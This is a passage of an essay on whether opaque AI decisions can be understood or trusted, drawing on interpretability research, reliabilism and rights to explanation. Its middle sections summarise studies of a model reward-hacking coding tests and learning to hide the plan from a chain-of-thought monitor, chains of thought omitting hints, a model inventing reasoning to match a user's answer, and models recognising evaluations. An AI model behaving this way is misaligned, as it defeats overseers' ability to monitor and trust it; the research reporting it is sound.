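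These results support the premise that models compute with our concepts, but other experiments found exceptions. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and replaced the representation of "Spanish" in its internal activity with that of "French". When asked what language the passage was in, the model answered French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish, so something other than the replaced representation was guiding its writing. Similarly, the model broke lines of text at the right width, but numbers appeared in the lens only when a question required the count.

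Gurnee and colleagues suggest that models use word-ready representations for reports and flexible reasoning, and handle routine work without them. The researchers can't yet predict which tasks will involve these representations. A model that has processed thousands of loan applications might use them to refuse one, as it does when it names an author, or it might refuse without them, as it does when it continues a Spanish passage. If it refuses without them, the concepts it would mention if asked might have little to do with the refusal.

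The lens covers only concepts that the model's vocabulary has a single token for, and some of its lists make no sense to the researchers. It also doesn't show how the concepts relate to each other. A list containing "illness", "income" and "refuse" wouldn't show whether the model treated the illness as an excuse for the applicant's low income or as a reason to expect more trouble.

Anthropic tested its own models, so outside checks matter. *External commentary* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic invited, includes a check by Neel Nanda, who leads research on the internals of language models at Google DeepMind. Nanda repeated parts of the work on the open model Qwen 3.6 27B and found the main pattern convincing, but his versions of the arithmetic and rhyming experiments failed, perhaps because his team made mistakes or because Qwen is less capable. In his questions with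 a hidden step, swapping the final answer worked better than swapping the hidden concept, so that test didn't show Qwen reasoning through the hidden step. Nanda also points out that the lens finds the variables a model is using but shows little about how the model computes them.

### Familiar concepts in unfamiliar procedures

Addition shows why the procedure matters. To add 36 and 59, most people add 6 and 9 to get 15, write down the 5, carry the 1, and add 3, 5 and 1 to get 9. Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added the same numbers and found two processes running in parallel. One estimated the rough size of the answer, at around 92. The other used only the last digits. Activity patterns that responded to a number ending in 6 together with one ending in 9 promoted answers ending in 5, like an entry in a memorized table. The number nearest 92 that ends in 5 is 95, the correct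 answer.

When Lindsey and colleagues asked the model how it had got 95, it described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. Many people explain addition this way in the text the model learned from. The explanation also works as a justification, since anyone can use it to check that 95 is correct, but it doesn't describe the process the researchers found.

The difference would matter to an engineer who wants to predict mistakes. Someone who forgets to carry gets 85. This mistake always makes the answer too low, and it only happens in sums that need carrying. A model that estimated too high could answer 105, and it could make the same kind of mistake when there is nothing to carry.

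People can understand every part of the model's procedure. "About 92" and "ends in 5" are ordinary ideas, and a child could follow the method if someone explained it. But people couldn't work out the method by asking the model, or from knowing that it had learned arithmetic from them. Researchers with access to the model's internal activity had to find it.

Other models add differently. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that three mid-sized language models represent numbers along a helix, a curve like a coiled spring. They propose that the models add by combining positions on the helix, somewhat like moving a hand around a clock. Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of neural networks, found that when Llama 3.1 8B works out which month comes six months after August, it turns August into 8, adds 6 to get 14, and turns 14 into February.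 Most people would probably count through the months or picture the calendar.

*Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* (2024) examined small networks trained on arithmetic rather than on human prose. These networks compute carries, first for single digits and then across several, and when the researchers intervened on the parts responsible, the outputs changed exactly as predicted. The networks learned to carry without any written explanation of it, whereas Claude 3.5 Haiku used a different method even though its training data must have included many such explanations. Evidently, the source of a network's concepts does not reliably predict how the network will combine them.

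### Strategies that nobody wrote down

Training by reward can take a model's methods further from anything in human writing. In its simplest form, each update to the weights θ follows this rule:

Δθ = η (R − b) ∇ log P(y | x)

The model receives x, such as a loan application, and writes y, including its reasoning. R is the reward, b is the average reward, and η sets the step size. The update makes everything in y more probable if the reward was above average and less probable if it was below. The rule contains no term for whether a person would have reasoned this way or whether anyone has described the strategy.

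Suppose the bank rewards its model whenever a borrower it approved repays. If people who send their letters as neatly named files repay slightly more often, training may teach the model to favour them. Everyone knows what a file name is, but no banker wrote this rule or would think to ask about it. A strategy that combined hundreds of such weak cues would be even harder to recognize, even if each cue had a name.

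In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI rewarded a model for writing programs that passed a set of tests. The model learned that it could sometimes make the program quit before the tests ran, which the software counted as a pass. Its chain of thought often stated this plan. A second model caught 95% of these cases when it read the chain of thought, but only 60% when it saw just the actions. When the researchers also penalized the first model for reasoning that revealed such plans, it learned to keep cheating without writing about it.

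### Whether written reasoning mentions what mattered

The chain of thought is the most obvious place to look for an explanation in our own terms. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues tested how often it reveals what influenced an answer. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint in the prompt. Some hints were fairly innocent, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thought the answer was A, while others were improper, such as the correct answer left visible in the code that would mark the test. If a model switched to the hinted answer when the hint was included, the hint had probably influenced it, and they checked whether its chain of thought mentioned this influence.

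Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned using the hint in 25% of such cases on average, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. For the improper hints, the figures were 20% and 29%. Chains of thought that left out the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so a lack of space doesn't explain the omissions.

In a further experiment, they rewarded a model for choosing wrong answers that hints pointed to. It learned to do this on more than 99% of questions, but in five of the six versions of the experiment it mentioned the hints less than 2% of the time. The reward depended only on the answer, so the model was not penalized for mentioning the hints, but it could also earn the reward without giving its real reason.

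Both models date from early 2025, so these rates may not hold for current ones. The tests also used hints that a model can follow without any reasoning. But Scott Emmons and colleagues argue in *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025) that when a task is too hard to do without written steps, a model has to write down at least some of the reasoning it depends on. They found that models needed considerable help to hide that reasoning. A chain of thought may therefore reveal a complicated plan quite reliably but omit a simple bias. The simple bias is the greater worry for the loan applicant, because a model can penalize a foreign name without writing out any reasoning.

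Lindsey and colleagues found both honest and misleading reasoning in one model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. When it had to find the square root of 0.64, its internal activity showed that it worked out the root of 64, as it wrote in its steps, and it reached the right answer even when the user suggested a wrong one. In another problem, it had to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5, but it can't compute that cosine internally. The user said he had got 4, and the model wrote that the cosine was 0.8, apparently because 4 divided by 5 is 0.8. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, the model's written calculation changed to fit it.

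A reader of the written solution would recognize every concept in it, including the division of 4 by 5, and still be wrong about what the answer depended on. This is the main problem with the fourth premise. We can understand a computation made with our concepts if someone describes it accurately, but familiar concepts also make it easy to write a plausible description of a computation that never took place. People do the same when they explain a choice they didn't make.

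### What is lost if reasoning moves out of words

Even an incomplete record is useful. The cheating in the programming tests was easier to catch because the model wrote about it. Nanda argues that this should hold more generally, because models need written steps for hard problems and so tend to put their intermediate results where people can read them. Gurnee and colleagues found evidence of this when they suppressed the ten most active word directions at each point in the text. Performance on school mathematics problems fell much less when the model wrote out its steps than when it had to answer directly. Writing the steps apparently replaced some of the computation the model would otherwise have had to do internally. Nanda doesn't expect monitoring of written reasoning to work forever, because larger models can do more in a single pass through their layers.

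Developers could also deliberately move reasoning out of words. A model can feed its internal vectors back into itself instead of turning them into text first, and Xie and Alanwar cite systems of this type that beat written chains of thought on several tasks. They argue that a model should use language to communicate with people but not to reason internally. As a comparison, they cite people with severe aphasia, who have lost most of their language but can still do algebra. They accept that people can no longer audit a model's reasoning if it leaves language out.

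They illustrate the choice with a demonstration from early 2025. Two voice agents spoke English until each established that the other was also an AI, then switched to modem-like sounds that no human listener could follow. The agents had no reason to keep using a slow human language, but a person would have needed a decoder to learn what they had agreed on.

An inspector who suspects the bank's model of discrimination can read its written reasoning for mentions of nationality. She may miss cases, since the reasoning can leave things out, but she may also notice a factor she hadn't thought of. If the model reasoned in vectors, she would need a probe for each factor, or something like the Jacobian lens to turn the vectors into words. Nanda warns that this may not work on models trained heavily to reason without words, because their representations could drift away from the directions that correspond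 to human language.

### A system that learned without human games

The company DeepMind gave its chess program, AlphaZero, the rules of the game and had it improve by playing against itself, without showing it any human games. If people could understand only systems that had learned from humans, they should not have been able to understand AlphaZero's play.

In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022), Thomas McGrath and colleagues used probes to read many concepts that chess players use from AlphaZero's internal activity, including which side is ahead in pieces and how safe a king is. This is probably because AlphaZero and human players face the same board and rules. Losing a queen is bad for anyone, so any good player has reason to keep track of it. Systems can therefore come to share concepts by dealing with the same things, not only by learning them from each other.

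AlphaZero also plays moves that strong players find strange. Lisa Schut and colleagues asked whether people could learn the ideas behind them in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap through Concept Discovery and Transfer in AlphaZero* (2025). For a given position, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero preferred with lines it had considered and rejected. Let z⁺ be its internal activity along the preferred line and z⁻ the activity at the same point along a rejected one. They looked for a direction v, using as few components as possible, such that

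v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at every step. A direction like this picks out something that the preferred line has more of, though it comes without a name. They kept only those that a weaker version of AlphaZero could learn from examples, and that appeared in AlphaZero's games but were poorly represented in human ones.

Four leading grandmasters then chose moves in positions that illustrated the concepts. Next they saw how AlphaZero would continue from those positions, without any explanation in words. Finally they chose moves in new positions that illustrated the same concepts. All four found AlphaZero's move more often in the new positions than in the first set, by 6 to 42 percentage points.

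The study is encouraging but small. Each stage had roughly a dozen positions, so the lowest gain amounts to about one more correct move. The study had no comparison group of players who practised without seeing AlphaZero's solutions, so some of the improvement may have come from practice or from easier positions. The score also measures agreement with AlphaZero, and a player can find the right move without understanding why it works. The players were among the best in the world and could draw on a lifetime of chess to make sense of an unexplained move, whereas a loan applicant has no similar expertise in lending.

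The addition and hint experiments therefore show that a shared origin is not enough for understanding, and the chess results suggest that it isn't strictly necessary either. But it does make understanding much easier. Schut and colleagues had to extract ideas that had no names, discard the ones that couldn't be taught and recruit grandmasters to learn the rest. The applicant can start with a guess in plain English, such as that her illness counted against her, because the model's concept of illness is close enough to hers for the guess to make sense. The bank can test the guess by deleting the sentence about her illness and running the application again. If the model still refuses her, she has good reason to look for another explanation, even if its chain of thought is almost entirely about her illness.

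## When a good track record can stand in for an explanation

Even after many such tests, the bank may not know why its model refused the applicant. It could still defend the refusal by arguing that nobody needs to explain how the model reached this decision if thousands of its earlier ones turned out well.

Doctors have long relied on this kind of argument. They gave people aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone understood how it works, and they have prescribed lithium to steady patients' moods for more than half a century without a settled explanation. In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London used such drugs to defend opaque medical AI. His argument runs roughly as follows:

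1. Doctors may reasonably use a drug that has done well in careful trials, even if nobody can explain why it works.
2. What makes this reasonable is the trials, since theories about how treatments work are often wrong.
3. Researchers can test an opaque system just as carefully.
4. Therefore doctors may reasonably use an opaque system for the tasks on which it has done well in such tests.

The history of radical mastectomy supports the second premise. Surgeons long preferred the operation because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would keep breast cancer from returning, until clinical trials showed that they were wrong. London concludes that rejecting a more accurate system because it is opaque can lead to deaths, and he calls a blanket preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice". Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022) defend readable systems against that charge in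 *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*.

The third premise, that researchers can test a system as carefully as a drug, is weaker. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a review of the debate, records the objection that the results of drug trials often carry over to ordinary practice, while a machine-learning model can do much worse in another hospital in the same city. Language models are even harder to test because they answer an unlimited range of questions, and a trial of a model's advice on hips is little evidence about its advice on hearts. Developers also replace them often, and each new version needs its own trial, much as a new drug would. London would use each system only for the decisions on which researchers have tested it, and would keep checking it in use. With those limits, his argument is strong for a program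 that looks for one disease in photographs of the retina, and much weaker for a general assistant.

The comparison with lithium is also imperfect because a doctor who can't explain how lithium works can still explain why she prescribes it to a patient with bipolar disorder: it helped people with that disorder in trials. If an opaque system recommends lithium, she may not know which facts about the patient mattered. Chan (2023) argues in *Black-box assisted medical decisions* that doctors who can't explain their advice give worse care, partly because explanations help patients stick with treatments that have unpleasant side effects.

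### Reliability without insight

According to process reliabilism, the philosophical theory behind London's position, a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs, whether or not the believer can explain the process. Most people can't explain how they recognize a friend's face, for instance, but they are justified in believing that it is their friend. Alvin Goldman, who developed the theory, compared a reliable process to a good espresso machine. If a good machine made today's cup, tomorrow's will probably be good too, but a lucky cup from a bad machine is no reason to expect another good one.

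Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, apply this to computer simulations with too many steps for anyone to check. On their "computational reliabilism", a researcher is justified in believing a result if it comes from a reliable simulation. They name four sources of evidence that a simulation is reliable:

- Verification and validation. Verification checks that the program solves its equations correctly, and validation compares its results with measurements.
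- Robustness, meaning that differently built models give the same result. Two simulations of an epidemic, one of individual Italians and one of whole populations, agreed closely on when it would peak, although the second had 5 to 10% more people infected.
- The history of successes and failures with the techniques involved.
- Expert knowledge of which assumptions and results are plausible.

Durán and Formanek treat verification and validation as strong evidence, but expert judgement as weak evidence on its own. Unlike Goldman, they also expect researchers to have reasons for thinking each source is reliable, and they admit they can't say where this chain of reasons ends.

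Language models have only some of these sources. Researchers can validate a model wherever they know the right answers, but they can't verify it as they would a simulation, because nobody has written down equations that determine which hips need surgery. Agreement among language models is also weaker evidence than agreement among simulations built on different assumptions, because language models learn from much the same text. *The Grounding Gap* found that the models resembled one another much more than they resembled people.

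Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, extends the theory to machine learning and argues that accuracy isn't enough for reliability. His example is a network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained in 2016 to sort about 1,850 identity photographs into "criminal" and "non-criminal". Its AUC, a common measure of how well a model separates two groups, was 0.954, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When Wu and Zhang assigned the labels at random and retrained the network, it did no better than guessing, so the original result reflected some real difference between the two sets of photographs. Durán still denies that this could justify calling anyone a criminal, because who counts as a criminal depends on laws and social conditions that can't be seen in a face. He therefore also looks for a connection to accepted scientific knowledge and for scrutiny by a wider community.

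These additions make the theory more plausible but weaken the case for relying on a record alone, because judging whether a system's categories fit accepted knowledge requires some knowledge of what the system does. A stricter reliabilist could reject the face classifier more simply, by predicting that it would fail on a larger and more varied set of faces, as Durán also suspects.

### What an expert has that a model may lack

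People often believe experts whose reasoning they can't check. John Hardwig argued in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) that this can be more rational than trying to think everything through for oneself. One of his examples was a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have done all the work alone. A patient who takes her surgeon's word about her hip depends on someone else's knowledge in the same way.

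In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), Goldman listed what a layperson can use to choose between experts: their arguments, the agreement of other experts, their credentials, their interests and biases, and their track records. An opaque model offers much less of this evidence. Any argument it writes may not describe how it reached its answer.

A surgeon can also lose her licence for operating needlessly, so she has a reason to be careful even in cases that nobody tests. A model has no licence to lose, and if the hospital or the developer accepts liability instead, the people with a reason to be careful may never have looked at the patient. The surgeon's motives are also fairly easy to guess. A patient who knows that surgeons earn more by operating can get a second opinion from a doctor who wouldn't earn more from the operation. Post-training can give a model a tendency to please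 people, but the patient has no equally simple way to find out how strong that tendency is.

People also know a good deal about how other people fail. Tired surgeons overlook things and inexperienced ones miss rare diseases, so colleagues check for these mistakes. A model may solve a hard case and fail on one that any student would get right. If 500 hospitals use the same model, they may all make the same mistake, whereas 500 surgeons would make different ones.

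However, researchers can gather much better evidence about a model's record than about any one surgeon's, because they can test the model far more thoroughly. They can give it 3,000 cases in an afternoon, or the same case twice with only the patient's insurance changed.

### What 3,000 correct answers show

Suppose that a model makes no errors on 3,000 independent test cases. If its true error rate is p, the chance of no errors in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the error rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

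(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

For n = 3,000, the bound is about 0.1%. The true rate could be higher, but then the model would have had less than a one-in-twenty chance of a perfect score.

Suppose 60 of the 3,000 patients had a rare hip condition. For them, n = 60 and the bound is about 5%. A model that got 5% of these patients wrong and made no other mistakes would have an overall error rate of only 0.1%, because they are 2% of the total. To lower the bound for the rare condition to 0.1%, testers would need 3,000 patients who have it, which would mean testing about 150,000 patients if they were selected at random.

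A patient with the rare condition should therefore give more weight to the 5%. But she also belongs to smaller groups. If only three of the 60 were over 80, as she is, the bound for that group is 63%. Any decision comes from a process that we can describe broadly or narrowly, and its reliability depends on the description. Philosophers call this the generality problem for reliabilism. Deciding whether age matters here takes some knowledge of hips or of the model, not just a count of past successes, so even relying on a track record requires a little understanding.

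The calculation also assumes that future cases resemble the tested ones. Huang and Grote (2026) explain in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* that the error rate on a test reliably estimates the error rate in use if the test is large enough and both sets of cases come from the same distribution. Under those conditions, we can know how reliable a model is without seeing inside it. But suppose a specialist clinic adopts the hip model, and 20% of its patients have the rare condition. If the model gets 5% of those cases wrong, its overall error rate rises from 0.1% to 1%, even though the model hasn't changed. If the clinic also uses a type of scanner that was missing from the test, the calculation gives no bound.

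Durán describes IBM's Watson for Oncology, a system for recommending cancer treatments that seems to have been reliable only locally. It reportedly did well in the United States, although some reports say that IBM exaggerated its abilities. In South Korea and Denmark, only a fraction of its recommendations came close to those of local doctors. Some of the difference may reflect how doctors practise in each country.

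The bank's record has a different gap, because the bank learns whether the people it approved repaid their loans but never learns whether the people it refused would have. So even a perfect record of approvals is no evidence that the bank was right to refuse this applicant.

We also learn less from a test if the system can recognize it. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected laboratory emissions tests and turned on full pollution controls only during them. Language models can often recognize tests too. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) found that the best model studied distinguished records of tests from records of real use with an AUC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people. A model that recognizes a test can behave differently in it, though it may not. If a model recognized 98% of the 3,000 cases as tests and answered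 those differently, only 60 cases would show how it normally behaves. The bound would again be about 5%, even for ordinary patients. Testers can reduce this problem by checking a random sample of the model's decisions in real use.

### The pneumonia model and the asthma patients

A model can also pass a fair test for a reason that makes it dangerous in use. In the mid-1990s, researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that the most accurate models were neural networks. On one set of patients, the networks had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler statistical method.

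The researchers had also trained a less accurate system that produced readable rules. One of its rules was that patients with a history of asthma were *less* likely to die of pneumonia. Caruana (2017), in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, recalls that the team asked doctors, who consider asthma a serious risk for pneumonia patients but thought the pattern was probably real. People with asthma notice trouble breathing early and get to a doctor quickly, and hospitals often sent them straight to intensive care. This early, intensive treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients.

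The data therefore showed the chance of death for asthma patients who received that care, but to decide whom to send home, hospitals needed to know the chance of death without it. A larger test of the same kind would have measured the chance of death with care more precisely, but it would not have revealed the problem, because the asthma patients in it would have received the same intensive care.

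The researchers inferred that the neural networks must also have learned the asthma rule, since they were trained on the same data, but nobody found the rule inside them. The researchers could have corrected for asthma, but they couldn't tell what else the networks had learned, so they chose logistic regression for use on patients.

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a new type of readable model on 9,847 of these patients and tested it on another 4,352. The model adds up contributions from each fact about the patient and from some pairs of facts, and doctors can inspect each contribution on a graph. The asthma pattern appeared again. The model also gave a lower risk to patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, probably for similar reasons. Its AUC was 0.857, and Caruana describes it as being as accurate as the best of the old networks. Because the model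 was readable, the researchers could also repair it by changing the contribution from asthma.

London replies that the networks' predictions were correct for patients who received the usual care, and that the mistake would have been to use them for a decision nobody had tested them on. Caruana partly agrees, since he thinks an insurer that wants to forecast deaths should keep the asthma pattern. They disagree about how to find out that a model doesn't suit its purpose. London would test the decision in a trial, but a trial might send some asthma patients home before anyone noticed the problem. Reading the model is safer, but it helps only if the reader already knows that asthma is dangerous. The case is therefore a good reason to read models where people can, but it doesn't show that a readable model needs no trial.

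### Whether machines face a double standard

The surgeon's reasoning is partly opaque too. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, worry that critics hold automated decisions to an unrealistically high standard, possibly because they overestimate how transparent people are. Studies such as the one with the identical stockings support them on that point. Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, sets out their argument like this:

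1. Opaque AI decision-makers are at least as transparent as human ones.
2. If they are, then the concern that opaque AI should be more transparent is mistaken.
3. Therefore that concern is mistaken.

Hill attacks the second premise, which does seem weaker. If a bank's loan officers can't explain their refusals, that may be a reason to expect more of them rather than less of the software. Even if people and software are equally opaque, it can be justified to demand more transparency from one of them if it is easier to achieve there or prevents more harm.

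Günther and Kasirzadeh (2022), in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, defend a double standard under which algorithms should be more transparent than people in two kinds of situation. One reason to demand more of algorithms is that a biased model can harm loan applicants at every branch of a bank, not just one loan officer's customers. Another is that engineers can inspect and repair a model in ways that are impossible with a person.

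Zerilli and colleagues' worry is most convincing when a strict demand for explanations would lead an institution to replace an accurate system with people who make more mistakes and explain them no better. Whether a stricter demand is worthwhile depends on what it achieves. Reading the pneumonia rules revealed a danger that the test data had hidden, but requiring the bank's model to write a plausible paragraph about each refusal might reveal nothing. Fairness matters as well as accuracy, and *“Just” accuracy?* argues that fairness demands explanations when patients compete for scarce medical resources.

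### What a human picture of the world adds to a record

The readable pneumonia model had only 46 facts about each patient, and nothing in its data indicated that doctors fear asthma. A language model is trained on text containing many warnings about asthma and pneumonia, so it would probably not advise a patient with both to stay at home, even if nobody had ever tested it on such a patient. The picture of the world it learned from that text is a reason, beyond its track record, to expect it to behave in a familiar way in a new case. In Durán's terms, the model has some connection to accepted knowledge.

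This is a modest reason, because language models' concepts match human ones better in outline than in detail, and their procedures can be quite unlike ours. Further training could also undo the advantage. If a hospital rewarded a language model for predicting deaths in the hospital's records, the model might learn the asthma pattern despite everything it had read.

The gaps in a model's inherited picture of the world also suggest where it needs the most testing. Models' ratings matched people's poorly on movement and some of the senses, and models seldom mentioned feelings unless asked about them. Exam questions would mostly miss these weaknesses because they cover what is in textbooks. Anyone testing a model that advises hip patients should include many patients who can't kneel or whose pain is much worse than their scans suggest. A perfect score on those patients would be better evidence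 of the model's reliability than a perfect score on another thousand textbook cases.

### When reliance is reasonable

How good the record needs to be depends partly on how much harm an error would do. Müller notes that people demand much more justification when the stakes are high, as in courts and safety-critical work. But Chan would allow doctors to use an opaque system for patients in dire condition, when the stakes are also very high. These views are compatible if we compare the system with the best alternative. For example, a system's error rate of up to 5% is alarming if the surgeon is wrong in 1% of such cases, but attractive if she is wrong in 20%.

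An AI system also needs a stronger track record when nobody can stop or undo its decision. Wood and Rebera imagine an opaque system that mistakes an unarmed person for a threat. If it only alerts a guard, he can look at the video and see that the person has no weapon. If the same system controls an autonomous weapon, nobody may be able to stop the attack. A patient can stop an exercise that hurts but can't undo an operation, so a recommendation to try the exercise first can be accepted on a weaker record than a recommendation to operate, provided that waiting won't damage the joint.

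An independent check can make up for an imperfect track record. Chan compares a doctor's use of AI to a writer's use of a spellchecker, which points out possible mistakes for the writer to confirm. Suppose a surgeon and a model each miss 5% of dangerous cases. If their mistakes are independent, only 0.25% of dangerous cases will get past both. But if they always miss the same cases, perhaps because both rely on the same incomplete notes, the second check doesn't help. Chan acknowledges that doctors may become biased towards agreeing with the model, which is a good reason for the surgeon to reach her own decision before she sees the model's.

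A track record best justifies relying on an AI in cases that resemble the tested ones in relevant ways. For an unusual patient, a new scanner or a new version of the model, the hospital should require more checking, or return to its earlier practice until someone has tested the change.

When an answer is much easier to check than to produce, the track record of its source hardly matters. Most people would need a while to find two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051, but anyone can check that 83 × 97 works. Formal proofs are also easier to check than to produce. The author, human or machine, writes every step in a precise language, and a small program called a proof checker confirms that each step follows from the earlier ones by fixed rules. A mathematician can therefore accept such a proof even from a source that is usually wrong. In 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a proof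 of the four-colour theorem that a computer had checked in this way from beginning to end.

Few checks are as strict as this, so it helps to work out how much an ordinary one achieves. Suppose that a model is wrong half the time, and that a check passes every right answer and one wrong answer in 1,000. Among the answers that pass, the share that are wrong is

(0.5 × 0.001) / (0.5 × 0.001 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 0.1%

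That is about as good as the bound from 3,000 correct answers in a row, even though the model is right only half the time. But if only one in 1,000 of the model's answers is right, about half of the answers that pass the check will be wrong. So a check with even a small chance of error can't make up for a model that is almost never right.

Checking is harder when people disagree about what would count as a right answer. A surgeon can confirm that the model used the correct scan and that the patient's joint space is narrow. She can't confirm the recommendation to operate in the same way, because she will see how the patient does with the operation or without it, but not both. Even when a proof checker confirms that a proof establishes a formal statement, a mathematician still has to read the statement to make sure it means what she intended.

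## What is owed to the people a decision affects

Suppose a benefits agency helps with rent only for claimants with $10,000 or less in savings. A woman with $14,000 applies, and the agency sends her a letter saying "We have refused your claim." The refusal is correct under the agency's rule, and the software behind it may have an excellent record. But if she pays her rent of $1,000 a month out of her savings, she will qualify in four months. Nobody has told her about the limit, so she may never apply again.

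She also can't tell this refusal from a mistaken one. If $6,000 of the money belonged to her mother, she would have only $8,000, but the agency would have sent the same letter, and she wouldn't know she needed to prove whose money it was. So even a correct decision can leave someone worse off if it comes without reasons. Whether it also wrongs them depends on whether the agency owed them those reasons.

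### Reasons for planning and for complaint

Vredenburgh (2022), in *The Right to Explanation*, argues that institutions like this agency do owe people reasons. Her argument rests on what she calls informed self-advocacy, which is people's ability to influence the rules they live under, plan around them and get mistakes corrected. It runs roughly as follows:

1. People can't avoid some of the institutions that have power over them, such as courts, benefits agencies and lenders.
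2. Such an institution is fair and legitimate only if people can engage in informed self-advocacy within it.
3. They can't do so without knowing the relevant rules and the reasons for them.
4. Institutions can provide this information at a tolerable cost.
5. Therefore people have a right to it.

One could object to the third premise by saying that evidence of a mistake is enough. Vredenburgh answers with the case of Kyle Behm, who applied for several low-skill service jobs in 2012 and 2013 and was turned down for all of them. Each application included a personality test, and a friend told him he had got the lowest score, "red". Behm had bipolar disorder, though earlier employers had not complained about his behavior. His father, a retired lawyer, recognized possible discrimination and filed a complaint. Most people with the same evidence but no lawyer in the family would probably have done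 nothing. Vredenburgh concludes that applicants also need to know why an employer thinks a test score is relevant, because otherwise they can't judge whether it is.

The fourth premise is the most disputed. A simple explanation may leave out what mattered, while a detailed one may be expensive to produce and impossible for most people to follow. Vredenburgh proposes that institutions explain their main rules in general terms and provide free advisers. When Indiana tried to automate its welfare decisions, people received notices about a "failure to cooperate" and no longer had a caseworker to tell them which signature was missing.

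In *No right to an explanation*, Karlan and Kugelberg argue that in most cases people have no such right. Huang and Grote report that critics commonly worry the right would demand far more transparency than people now expect of service industries, public policy or even science. This is a minor concern for a savings limit, which takes one sentence to explain. It is more serious for a system that weighs hundreds of facts, where advisers would account for much of the cost.

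### Reasons owed to the public

Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations*, starts from power rather than from one person's plans. He imagines a town whose computer picks 1,000 litter constables at random, notifies only them and keeps no record. The next day, one of them orders you to pick up some litter. Lazar argues that the town has failed to give her authority over you, because nobody can find out whether it appointed her. He applies the same reasoning to opaque software:

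1. Unless the stakes are overwhelming, people may exercise power over others only if they follow proper procedures and the community has authorized them.
2. They meet these conditions only if members of the community can find out whether they do.
3. Members can find out only if those in power can explain how they make decisions.
4. Therefore those who exercise power through opaque software must be able to explain how they make decisions.

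The second premise seems too strong. If an agency followed its rules perfectly but in secret, it would be more natural to say that it acted properly but nobody could know it. Lazar replies that people who can't tell whether an institution treats them as equals don't have an equal relationship with it. But he can reach his conclusion from the weaker premise that nobody can hold an agency to its rules without knowing whether it follows them.

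London's defense of opaque medicine suggests the objection that accuracy matters more than explanations when the stakes are high. Lazar answers that the same argument would favor a wise dictator over a democracy. He adds that medicine has three features that many other uses of power lack: researchers can test treatments in trials, patients have good reason to trust their doctors, and doctors and patients both want the patient to get better. A benefits agency, by contrast, may save money by refusing people, and it may never learn what happened to those it refused.

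Lazar thinks the agency owes its explanation mainly to the political community and only partly to the claimant. The agency could therefore explain its policy of using the system without explaining each output. The public would need to know which rules the system applies, what data it uses, who approved it and whether it treats similar people alike. If publishing all the details would help people cheat, the agency could explain them to elected representatives. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, similarly argues that institutions needn't be able to analyze every output, as long as they publish stable principles, send short letters explaining serious decisions and give people a predictable way to have decisions reviewed.

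Australia's "Robodebt" scandal shows how explaining a policy can help people correct errors. The government used software to find people who had supposedly received too much in benefits, spreading each person's yearly income evenly over 26 fortnights. Someone who earned $26,000 in the first half of the year and nothing in the second appeared to have earned $1,000 every fortnight, including those when she had no work and rightly claimed benefits. Vredenburgh reports that once campaigners publicized the method, people could correct mistaken debts without a detailed explanation of their own case.

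That worked because the mistake was in the rule and affected everyone with irregular earnings. A general explanation would be much less help to the woman whose $14,000 included $6,000 of her mother's money. Even if she knew about the savings limit, she couldn't challenge her refusal effectively without knowing that the agency had counted all $14,000 as hers. The public doesn't need that figure to judge the policy.

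### Four things a claimant can get separately

An explanation is an account of how the agency reached its decision. A justification is a good reason for the decision, whether or not the agency acted on it. A chance to contest means that someone with the power to change the decision will consider the claimant's objection. A remedy repairs the harm, for example by paying the rent support she missed. The table shows how the woman whose mother owns part of the money could get one of these without the others. Only the second row assumes that all the money belongs to the woman, because otherwise the refusal would have no justification.

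| What she gets | What happens | What she still lacks |
|---|---|---|
| An explanation | The letter gives the limit and the $14,000 figure, but the agency hears no appeals | Any way to use her proof that $6,000 is her mother's |
| A justification | The rule is fair and the agency applied it correctly, but the letter gives no reason | The information that she could qualify in four months |
| A chance to contest | The letter comes with an appeal form but no reasons, so she sends in her payslips | The information that her savings were the problem |
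| A remedy | The agency finds its mistake and pays her the missing money without comment | Any assurance that it won't count her mother's money again next year |

Vredenburgh makes the same point about explanations and appeals. People who know why an agency refused their claim still can't get the refusal overturned if there is no appeals process, and an appeals process does little good if they can't tell whether to appeal.

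### What "you would have been accepted if..." lets a person challenge

The agency could tell her, "We would have accepted your claim if you had had $4,000 less in savings." This is a counterfactual explanation, and it helps people plan. Huang and Grote (2026) ask how well such explanations help people contest a past decision. They think the information must at least show a serious enough possibility of error to trigger a review, but needn't prove that the decision was wrong.

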